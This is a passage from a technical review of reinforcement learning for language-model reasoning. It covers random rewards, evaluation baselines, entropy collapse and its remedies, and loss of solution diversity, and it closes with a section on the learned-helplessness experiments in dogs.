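Neither model could complete any truncated Operation question, yet both improved on that test with random rewards. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help on tasks where the model often finds a correct answer within several attempts, even if a single attempt usually fails. Qwen's improvement on SynLogic does not fit this conclusion, because they count SynLogic among the tasks Qwen is poor at. Contamination may account for part of the gain on MATH-500, but it cannot be the general explanation.

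### Weak evaluation baselines

A model can also appear to improve because its starting score was underestimated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the starting model did when properly tested. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could therefore have produced the same gains without any training. Some of the official Qwen scores came from prompts with worked examples, so the two sets of scores aren't fully comparable.

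Shao and colleagues' own results support this criticism. Adding one sentence about Python to the prompt raised Qwen's score by 15 points, and even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could raise it considerably. Mao and colleagues also found that OLMo-3-7B, at the end of its main pretraining, scored 15.5% on arithmetic problems when the scorer read the whole output and 53% when it read only the first block. The model often answered the question and then invented a new one, and the scorer could take a number from the invented question.

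According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains to features of the algorithm and flaws in evaluation, and found that random rewards didn't improve reasoning consistently and sometimes damaged it. If most of the 21.4-point gain came from better formatting or from choosing a better style of solution, the model did not become much better at mathematics. But training did change the model's habits in a useful way, and a low starting score does not explain why random rewards would do that.

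### The starting model's strength

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on how often the model is already right. Suppose $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct. They add up the correct rollouts' rewards, minus the group mean, and compare the total under a true checker with the total under coin flips. The difference, which they call damage, has a mean and variance of

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

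With 16 rollouts, the mean damage is 4 if eight are correct and 0.94 if 15 are. The damage is therefore smaller for stronger models, and Chen and colleagues argue that this makes them more likely to improve.

The calculation explains stability better than it explains improvement. A true checker would give the correct rollouts a total of exactly $n(G-n)/G$, so the coin flips destroy the whole signal on average, however strong the model is. The damage is smaller for a strong model only because there was less signal to lose. The formula is also symmetrical, so the damage is the same with four correct rollouts out of 16 as with twelve. The falling variance fits the observation that models starting near 70% accuracy had smoother training curves than those starting near 50%.

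The experiments show that a model's strength affects how much it gains from random rewards. On difficult AIME problems, QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama model improved early in training, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without much progress. On the easier problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than the stronger models despite possible contamination, so contamination alone is not enough to produce their gains. The distilled Llama model is a poor test of whether contamination is necessary, because both its base model and its teacher showed signs of contamination with MATH-500.

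### The same rollouts and rewards, two different learners

A stronger model writes better answers, and it may also respond differently to the same answers. Mao and colleagues separated these possibilities using two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B. They took one from the end of main pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage that uses a smaller, selected mixture of texts, including school-style mathematics problems.

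Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 generated arithmetic problems, and a coin flip set the reward for each answer. Both checkpoints then trained on both sets of answers, and both learners received the same rewards. The researchers repeated this 16 times. Training used no clipping and no KL penalty. The table gives accuracy on 200 other problems.

| Source of the answers | Learner | Accuracy before | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
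|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

When trained on the same mid-training answers, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. Training rewarded the same mistakes and penalized the same correct answers in both cases, so rollout quality cannot explain the difference, and something about the learner must contribute to it.

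The 16 runs behind the 13.7-point mean varied widely. Six improved by more than ten points, and the median run gained only 5.5. The difference of 10.7 points between the two learners has a 95% interval of 3.3 to 19.0. However, only one of the six planned tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the later checkpoint changed more, in either direction, when both checkpoints learned from the earlier one's answers.

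The results also depend on how answers are scored. When a second scorer ignored any new question the model invented after its answer, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%, which reverses their order. Under this scorer, training on the mid-training answers lowered the earlier checkpoint to 21.2% on average and raised the later one to 39.3%, slightly below where the earlier one had started. Mid-training may have introduced output habits that hid some of the model's ability, and random updates may have partly undone them, but the experiment can't confirm this.

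### Prompts made of random tokens

Even if the reward contains no information, the prompt may provide some. Mao and colleagues used coin-flip rewards to train a checkpoint from the end of mid-training on five kinds of prompt. Before this training, the checkpoint solved 20.5% of the arithmetic test problems. The first four kinds of prompt included an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning.

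| Content of the prompts | Runs | Mean final accuracy | Best run | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| The same problems, words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

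When a model was trained on random tokens with coin-flip rewards, adding an instruction to do mathematics made the changes in its arithmetic score more extreme and slightly worse on average. Half the runs with the instruction changed by more than ten points in one direction or the other, compared with none of the runs without it, and this difference is highly significant. Four runs with the instruction improved greatly, so a model can apparently get much better at arithmetic this way. No run without the instruction made large gains, but that difference could be due to chance.

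Training on random tokens alone still changed the weights, and the trained parameters were about as large as in the runs with the instruction. This fits the covariance formula. An instruction to solve a problem makes the model attempt something like a solution, so the random updates change the parameters that shape its solutions. The prompts with and without the instruction also used different sets of allowed tokens, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference in results.

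### Three stages of pretraining

Mao and colleagues use random rewards to measure what they call reachability, the highest expected performance that training can achieve from a given starting model within fixed limits. They trained 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 on arithmetic, both with true rewards and with rewards set by coin flips. They describe three stages. In the first, the dormant stage, neither kind of reward helps. In the second, the receptive stage, only true rewards help. In the third, the autodidactic stage, random rewards can also produce large gains.

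| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Mean gain, true rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pretraining, 3.9 trillion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Mid-training, 5 billion more tokens | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

The evidence for the receptive stage is strong. Two checkpoints both scored 3.5% before training, but with true rewards the best score was 8.5% for one and 55.0% for the other, so a model's current score can be a poor predictor of how much it will improve with training.

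The apparent effect of mid-training depends more on the measure used. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints finished at 50% or above, while 15 of the 96 runs from mid-training checkpoints did. The mean gain for each of the twelve mid-training checkpoints ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three gained more than ten points. The average gain over all 96 runs was 3.7 points, less than the gain at the end of pretraining. Mid-training mainly widened the range of outcomes. It also exposed the model to problems similar to those in the test, which may be why large improvements became possible.

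Of the 96 runs, 35 reached 50% at some evaluation, but 20 of these had fallen below it by the end. The 15 runs that ended at 50% or higher did not learn to answer in the requested format. When only answers in that format counted as correct, all 15 scored below 50%, and 11 of them scored zero.

These runs also included a small reference term that was not random. It was meant to act as a KL penalty, but its gradient makes every sampled token less likely, regardless of the reference model. With a weight of 0.01, it resembles the constant negative reward discussed earlier. The experiment with shared rollouts did not include this term.

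### Mean gain and best run

The best run is a poor guide to what a model learns from random rewards. Mao and colleagues prove that if the rewards are independent coin flips and nothing else in training uses the checker, replacing the checker with any other doesn't change the distribution of training runs. Even a checker that accepted only wrong answers would give the same distribution, so the model can't learn which answers are correct from the reward.

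Choosing the best run reintroduces information about correctness, because someone has to score the finished models against the right answers. Picking one of eight runs can add up to three bits of information about the checker, since $\log_2 8=3$, and a single bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one. In the experiment with random tokens and the maths instruction, the average run ended three points below the starting model and the best run ended 48 points above it. The definition of reachability uses expected performance, so the mean gain is the relevant estimate.

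Stopping a run at its highest score and choosing settings that worked before are also forms of selection. The researchers settled on their learning rate after 1,224 exploratory runs.

### What coin flips can and cannot put into a policy

Random rewards can change how often a model uses something it can already do, such as writing code, ending its answer in time or working through a problem step by step. If a model applies a useful habit inconsistently, some training runs will strengthen the habit and others will weaken it, though a bias such as the one introduced by clipping may shift the odds. Random rewards carry no information about which of two answers is right. If a task depends on a fact or rule that neither the model nor the prompt contains, training on these rewards will not supply it.

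A small amount of real information changes this. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checkers, describe the strength of the signal as

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. A fair coin makes both 50%, so $J$ is zero. Theory then predicts aimless drift, and experiments on code generation found no learning. In one experiment covered by the survey, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions reduced $J$ to 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

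Random rewards can also destroy what a model has learned from true rewards. Mao and colleagues trained the early mid-training checkpoint with true rewards for 50 steps and with coin-flip rewards for the next 450. Three of the five runs ended between 54% and 90.5%. The other two fell from 78.5% and 90.5% at step 100 to 1.0% and 3.0% at the end.

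## Entropy collapse as a cause and a result of uninformative reward

Rewards from a sound checker usually lower policy entropy, often to nearly zero. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models achieved 76% of their eventual performance gain. Informative rewards can therefore make later rewards uninformative, because a policy with so little entropy gives nearly the same answer every time and its rollouts tend to earn the same reward.

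### The covariance rule

Cui and colleagues derived a rule for how a small update changes entropy. If a softmax policy gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi(y)$ and an update changes that answer's logit by $\Delta z(y)$, then

$$\Delta\mathcal H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\,\Delta z(y)\big).$$

The natural policy gradient changes each logit by $\eta A(y)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ is the advantage relative to the policy's average reward. Entropy then falls by $\eta$ times the covariance between log-probability and advantage. This means entropy falls when more likely answers tend to have higher advantages, and rises when less likely answers do.

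Suppose a policy has three answers and an entropy of 0.802, and only one answer earns a reward of 1.

| Answer | Probability | Log-probability | Advantage if A is right | Advantage if C is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −0.357 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.303 | −0.7 | +0.9 |

If the likely answer A is right, the covariance is +0.312. With a step size of 0.1, the rule predicts that entropy falls by 0.031, and the exact fall is 0.032. If the rare answer C is right, the covariance is −0.150, and entropy rises by 0.015. The ordinary gradient instead changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi(y)A(y)$. Entropy then changes in the same directions but by less, falling by 0.010 if A is right and rising by 0.003 if C is right.

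When a single answer with probability $p$ earns the reward, the covariance is $p(\log p+\mathcal H)$. Rewarding that answer lowers entropy only if $p$ exceeds $e^{-\mathcal H}$, which is 45% in this example. If C keeps earning the reward, entropy therefore rises at first and then falls towards zero as C's probability approaches 1.

If all three answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rule predicts no change in entropy. A constant reward therefore does not collapse entropy by itself in GRPO. Entropy can still fall without useful rewards, for example through committal behaviour when there is no baseline, or through clipping when rewards are random.

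Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, checked the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The rule predicted the direction of the entropy change between neighbouring checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. The prediction used the change in the logits between checkpoints, so the test confirms the link between logits and entropy, but not that advantages caused the logits to change. In *Recipe* (2025), a summary for users of the verl training library, Cui and colleagues report that the covariance between log-probability and advantage stayed positive during training, as we would expect from a model that already tends to give its better answers a higher probability.

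### From a sharper policy to tied groups

Eight rollouts from the policy in the table all give the same answer about 6% of the time. If training raises the probability of A to 95%, this happens 66% of the time, as in the earlier table of ties. A deterministic checker gives identical answers identical rewards, so each of these groups is tied. This completes the loop. Informative rewards sharpen the policy, the sharper policy gives the same answer more often, and when all its rollouts tie, the reward gradient for that question disappears.

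This does little harm if A is right, because the model has learned to answer the question. The loop is harmful if the model becomes certain of a wrong answer. Rewards on that question would discourage this, but updates from other questions could cause it. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that training on mathematics also lowered entropy on prompts from other domains, though by less. A model could therefore lose the variety it needs to solve a question before ever solving it.

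In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models as agents in simple games. They recorded the average reward and how much rewards varied within each group, which provides evidence about which falls first. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid, the spread of rewards under PPO dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In a bandit game, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, but the average reward kept rising until step 120. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the spread and the average fell together near step 10. Late in training, the bandit agent's reasoning had become repetitive, a pattern the researchers call the "Echo Trap".

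A fall in reward variance can therefore come before a fall in reward, but it does not always mean that training is failing. The Frozen Lake agent was performing almost perfectly when its reward variance fell, so some of the fall may reflect success. The runs also do not show that entropy fell before the rewards became equal. In the bandit and Sokoban runs with GRPO, collapse tended to come with rapid rises or erratic changes in entropy.

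Removing the prompts with the least varied rewards delayed or prevented collapse. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the prompts extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented collapse. GRPO benefited less, possibly because it already gives zero advantage to every rollout in a group with identical rewards, whereas errors in PPO's critic can give such rollouts nonzero advantages.

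The follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, describes a kind of collapse that entropy does not reveal. An agent can write varied reasoning for each prompt while using the same stock of phrases for all prompts. The paper calls this template collapse and separates the two kinds of variety with the identity

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

The entropy $H(Z)$ measures the total variety of the reasoning $Z$. The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$, which training logs usually track, measures its variety for a given prompt $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much information the reasoning carries about the prompt. In template collapse, $I(X;Z)$ falls while $H(Z\mid X)$ stays high.

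*RAGEN-2* attributes this to the KL and entropy terms, which dominate the update when reward variance is low. It tested this explanation by sorting Sokoban prompts by reward variance at each step and training four agents, each on one quarter of the prompts.

| Reward variance of the prompts | Success | Mutual information estimate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
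| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The agent trained on the quarter with the lowest reward variance had almost as much entropy as the one trained on the quarter with the highest, but only about half its success rate. The quarters probably also differed in difficulty, so reward variance may not explain the whole gap. Across prompts, the correlation between reward variance and entropy was only −0.14. Identical rollouts must receive the same reward, but quite different rollouts can also tie, so the feedback loop through entropy explains only some tied groups.

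### Why a right-or-wrong reward does not protect variety

A binary reward also does not distinguish between correct answers. If a theorem has ten valid proofs, a policy earns an average reward of 1 whether it always writes the same one or uses all ten equally. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that every mixture of correct answers has the same expected reward, so maximizing it does nothing to preserve any particular mixture.

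The path of training can nevertheless favour one answer. Suppose A and B are both right, with probabilities of 40% and 10%, and the remaining 50% goes to a wrong answer. If each answer has its own logit, the ordinary gradient changes the log-odds of A over B at a rate proportional to

$$(1-p)\,\big(\pi(A)-\pi(B)\big),$$

where $p$ is the total probability of a right answer. A starts ahead, so its lead grows until the policy stops making mistakes. Following the average update until $p$ reaches 99% leaves A with about 96% and B with about 3%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed but not the path. The natural gradient would keep the ratio at 4 to 1 and leave B with about 20%. Once the policy is always right, the rewards tie, and the reward gradient does nothing to bring B back.

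In principle, a KL penalty solves this problem. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so A and B keep their original ratio. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

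Real models may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained model generates each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot compare the last token with the first. The starting model generates a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The table shows the results of training to maximize the reward minus the KL penalty.

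| KL weight | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives about half its probability to the six correct sequences that the trained model abandons. The trained model can easily be right by repeating one token. A model with the same limitation could stay much closer to the filtered model, but the closest such model, by one standard measure, would be right only 39% of the time. When the KL penalty is weak, training favors accuracy over closeness to the filtered model.

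Dymetman presents the extension to language models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The toy experiment also shows that a more capable model would not necessarily avoid collapse. A model with access to both earlier tokens could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed under gradient ascent with a weak penalty.

### Fewer distinct solutions

Researchers usually measure this loss with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean and tested it on 200 new theorems. After GRPO without a KL penalty, the model did much better on a single attempt, but the starting model had overtaken it by the time each had 16 attempts per theorem. Training made many medium-difficulty theorems easy, but the trained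 model failed in all 256 attempts on some theorems that the starting model had occasionally proved. For one theorem, the trained model wrote 16 identical proofs.

They also trained models directly towards the filtered model, using a family of distance measures with an adjustable penalty for leaving out correct answers. The version with a strong penalty solved more theorems within 256 attempts than any other method they tested, and only three theorems became unsolvable, but it was less accurate than GRPO on a single attempt.

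According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), Yue and colleagues found the same loss of coverage and gain in single-attempt accuracy across algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Total coverage can fall even while a model learns to solve some new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but that others became unsolvable. Some of the newly solved problems were also lost by the twentieth epoch.

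*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measured solution diversity directly by sampling eight answers per problem and counting the distinct correct solutions beyond the first. After eight passes through the training data, this number had fallen by about 98% to 99% for a model with half a billion parameters and by 42% to 72% for larger ones. It sometimes fell even as the model solved more problems.

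The losses in mathematics experiments were smaller. Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by strategy and found that trained models kept between 84% and nearly 100% of the starting model's effective number of strategies. Models that kept more strategies also tended to have higher pass@64, though this comparison covers only five or six models at each size. Coverage does not always fall. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised average pass@64 on five mathematics tests from 68.4% to between 71% and 74%, but lowered it on tests of coding and instruction following from 55.3% to about 53%.

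### Positive advantages and overconfidence

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with parts of the GRPO update switched off. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with positive advantages, about the same as ordinary GRPO's 0.018, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with negative advantages. They conclude that positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. This resembles the committal behaviour described earlier, except that under the covariance rule, rewarding a rare token raises entropy.

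Training also made the model overconfident. Before GRPO, it generally gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Afterwards, both probabilities were higher and the gap was narrower, so the model's confidence was a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. An entropy bonus reduced the problem, and a negative bonus, which speeds up the collapse, made it worse. Changing the bonus deliberately gives better evidence than a correlation would that the collapse causes overconfidence, although the bonus may also affect confidence in other ways.

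The relation between entropy and accuracy depends on the task. In the same study, entropy correlated at −0.89 with average accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and at +0.63 with accuracy on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. On AIME 2025, the correlation was only 0.05. Entropy's correlation with pass@64 was close to 0.6 on two of the mathematics tests, so keeping entropy high seems to matter more when a user samples many answers.

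### Ways to keep entropy up

Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between entropy $\mathcal H$ and performance $R$ with the formula

$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal H}+b.$$

On this account, training trades entropy for accuracy, and performance reaches its ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. Keeping entropy up should therefore leave room for further improvement.

The simplest remedy is an entropy bonus. A fixed bonus is hard to tune because a small one does nothing and a large one makes entropy rise rapidly. An adaptive version addresses this by strengthening the bonus only when entropy falls below a target. Another remedy, reweighting, gives positive advantages less weight when entropy is too low.

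Covariance-based methods limit updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the collapse. Clip-Cov drops the updates for a sample of high-covariance tokens, typically 0.02% of all tokens, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance.

Asymmetric clipping raises the upper clip limit from 1.2 to, for example, 1.28, which lets rare tokens with positive advantages gain more probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that the upper limit lowers entropy by clipping positive-advantage updates, while the lower limit raises it by clipping negative-advantage updates.

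Jin and colleagues compared these remedies on the same model. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. All methods except the second took four update steps per batch.

| Method | Average accuracy | Pass@64 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.018 |
| GRPO, one step per batch | 44.1% | 74.4% | 0.118 |
| Asymmetric clipping | 44.0% | 73.8% | 0.539 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 45.4% | 73.8% | 0.309 |
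| Clip-Cov | 45.0% | 75.8% | 0.209 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5% | 74.4% | 0.197 |
| Reweighting guided by entropy | 45.7% | 73.2% | 0.187 |

Entropy varied by a factor of 30, but average accuracy varied by only about two points. The remedies had a larger effect on pass@64, and all of them beat GRPO with four steps. But taking one step per batch achieved about as much as most of them without any additional method. The differences in pass@64 are also uncertain because two of the tests have only 30 problems each.

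In the run with the adaptive bonus, entropy ended near its starting level of 0.37, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and surpassed that of GRPO without the bonus. A model can therefore improve without losing much entropy, which is evidence against reading the formula as a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy.

Covariance limits may help more in larger models. According to verl's *Recipe*, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 38.6% with GRPO to 40.4% and 40.6%, respectively. For Qwen2.5-32B, they raised it from 45.8% to 50.3% and 52.2%, compared with 47.2% for asymmetric clipping. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high. Yu and colleagues found that no method was consistently best at smaller sizes. Clip-Cov had the highest average with 3 billion parameters and KL-Cov with 7 billion, but each result comes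 from a single run.

*What Broke & Why* reports that Clip-Cov kept an agent's entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64 over a real training run. But when Yu and colleagues used Clip-Cov in a 7-billion-parameter run, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, and the model never recovered. Answers grew until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required box. Nearly every attempt then failed, so most updates had no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Limiting covariance can slow the loss of entropy while rewards differ, but it cannot restore a learning signal once rewards are equal.

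### When lower entropy does no harm

Some of the entropy that training removes comes from mistakes. For a checker that marks answers right or wrong, Yu and colleagues divide the entropy of whole answers exactly into

$$\mathcal H=h(p)+p\,\mathcal H_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,\mathcal H_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Here $p$ is the success rate, $h(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be right, and the other two entropies measure the variety among right answers and among wrong ones. Suppose a model is right half the time, with two equally likely right answers and eight equally likely wrong ones. Its entropy is 2.08. If training eliminates the wrong answers and leaves the right ones equally likely, entropy falls by two thirds, to 0.69, without any loss of useful variety.

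Mistakes do seem to account for a disproportionate share of the uncertainty. In all twelve trained models that Yu and colleagues compared, the average uncertainty per token was higher in wrong answers than in right ones. The difference remained when they compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, though in two models it could have been due to chance.

High entropy can also accompany poor performance. The model that Jin and colleagues trained only on negative advantages had the highest entropy in their study, but it solved 3.6% of the coding problems, the same as before training. The model trained with ordinary GRPO had almost no entropy left and solved 12.4%.

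The effect of a narrower policy depends partly on how many answers the user samples. GTPO, another variant of GRPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run. The GTPO-trained model scored 71.0% on MATH-500 when it gave one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next token, compared with 71.8% for GRPO. With 64 sampled answers per question, it solved 89.6% of the problems, compared with 93.0% for GRPO and 94.8% for the model before training.

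## Learned helplessness in animals and people: what the experiments showed

Random rewards push a fixed policy in no consistent direction, but outcomes unrelated to behaviour can have a consistent effect on animals. Many dogs given shocks they could not stop later failed to escape shocks they could have stopped. Psychologists named this learned helplessness, but the two who developed the theory later concluded that the helplessness is unlearned.

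### The 1967 experiment

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. They strapped each dog from two of the groups into a hammock, with a panel on either side of its head, and gave it 64 shocks about 90 seconds apart. In the escape group, pressing a panel ended the shock, which otherwise lasted 30 seconds. In the yoked group, pressing a panel did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the corresponding shock had lasted on average in the escape group, for a total of 226 seconds of shock. The escape dogs pressed faster and faster, while the yoked dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

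A day later, every dog had ten trials in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. Jumping the barrier ended the shock, or prevented it if the dog jumped before it started. If the dog had not jumped after 60 seconds, the trial ended.

| Group | Average time to jump | Average failures in ten trials | Dogs that failed at least nine trials |
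|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.0 s | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Never shocked | 25.9 s | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 s | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

The groups were small, but a difference of six failing dogs against none would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. When the researchers retested the six dogs a week later, five failed every trial again. Some yoked dogs jumped once and ended the shock but then went back to enduring it, whereas untrained dogs that escape once reliably escape again.

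The researchers had dropped two dogs from the escape group because the dogs did not learn to press the panel. This could have lowered the group's failure rate, but not by enough to explain the result. Even if both dogs had gone on to fail, the rate would have been two in ten, and one of them escaped normally in a later test.

### What yoking isolates, and Church's objection

A yoked subject receives the outcomes that another subject's behaviour produces, regardless of what the yoked subject does. Its outcomes are therefore a form of random reward. Both subjects get the same amount of shock, so pain or exhaustion alone should affect them equally. They differ in control, which is how much a subject's outcomes depend on its own actions.

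In 1964, the psychologist Russell Church objected that the design can favour the subject with control even if control itself has no effect. Individuals differ in sensitivity, and only the subject with control gets a dose that fits its own.

Suppose the harm from a shock equals its length in seconds multiplied by the dog's sensitivity. Half the dogs are sensitive, with a sensitivity of 2, and end the shock after 5 seconds. The other half are hardy, with a sensitivity of 1, and take 10 seconds. Every dog that controls the shock therefore suffers a harm of 10. If each yoked dog gets shocks of the same length as a random partner's, a sensitive dog paired with a hardy one suffers a harm of 20, and a hardy dog paired with a sensitive one suffers a harm of 5. If dogs fail the later test whenever the harm exceeds 12, a quarter of the yoked dogs fail, and none of the dogs with control do.

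Using average shock lengths, as Seligman and Maier did, does not solve the problem. Every yoked dog would then receive 7.5 seconds of shock, and the sensitive half of the group would suffer a harm of 15 and fail. Differences in sensitivity could produce the actual result only if they were large and the sensitive dogs ended their shocks sooner. The experiment did not measure either.

A second experiment by Seligman and Maier partly avoids the objection to yoking. Every dog shocked in the hammock received 64 shocks, each lasting exactly five seconds, and none could end them. Nine of these dogs had first practised escaping in the shuttle box, and they later escaped about as well as dogs that had not been shocked in the hammock. Nine dogs without this practice did much worse. The practised dogs also pressed the panels in the hammock more often, although pressing had no effect. The researchers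 later called the protective effect of practice immunization. To rule out familiarity with the box as the explanation, they gave nine other dogs shocks there that jumping did not end. These dogs were not protected, but this comparison again relied on yoking.

A dog that can end a shock by pressing a panel can also predict when the shock will end, but its yoked counterpart cannot. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype* describes evidence that the unpredictability of the shocks may be the underlying cause of the later deficit. Matching the lengths of the shocks cannot show whether the deficit comes from lack of control or from unpredictability.

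### The original account

The explanation from 1967, with later additions, has four steps:

1. Shock at first makes all the dogs struggle.
2. The yoked dogs learn that the end of the shock does not depend on anything they do.
3. They expect the same when they are shocked in a new place.
4. The hope of relief is what motivates an attempt to escape, so without it they try less. If one does jump, the old expectation also makes it harder to learn that jumping works.

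The second step was the controversial one. According to Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, most psychologists of the time held that relief simply strengthens whatever response came just before it. The new theory required animals to compare two probabilities. For any action $a$, there is no control if

$$P(\text{relief}\mid a)=P(\text{relief}\mid \text{not } a).$$

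Suppose a shock has a 20% chance of ending in any given second, whether or not the dog presses a panel. Relief will follow some presses by chance, so an animal that tracks only those pairings would learn to press. To learn that pressing is useless, it must also track relief that comes without a press. A policy gradient would not learn to press on average, because its expected update is zero when the reward doesn't depend on the action. It also wouldn't learn that pressing is useless, because the update rule keeps no separate record that pressing made no difference.

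Several findings supported the theory. Dogs that were paralysed with the drug curare during the first shocks also failed to escape later ones, so they had not just learned to hold still. Stronger shocks in the shuttle box did not remove the deficit, which counts against the idea that the dogs had got used to shock. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, reduced the failures by repeatedly forcing dogs to make the response that ended the shock. The theory predicts this, because a dog that never jumps cannot find out that jumping works. By 1976, when Maier and Seligman published *Learned Helplessness*, the theory covered effects on motivation, thinking and emotion.

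The theory was less able to explain why the deficit usually disappeared within two or three days of the uncontrollable shocks, since a learned expectation should last longer. The five dogs that still failed after a week had already failed in the shuttle box. Seligman and Maier suggested that a temporary emotional state had become associated with the box.

### The reversal

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their original theory. They concluded that passivity is the unlearned, default response to prolonged shock, and that learning they have control prevents animals from becoming passive.

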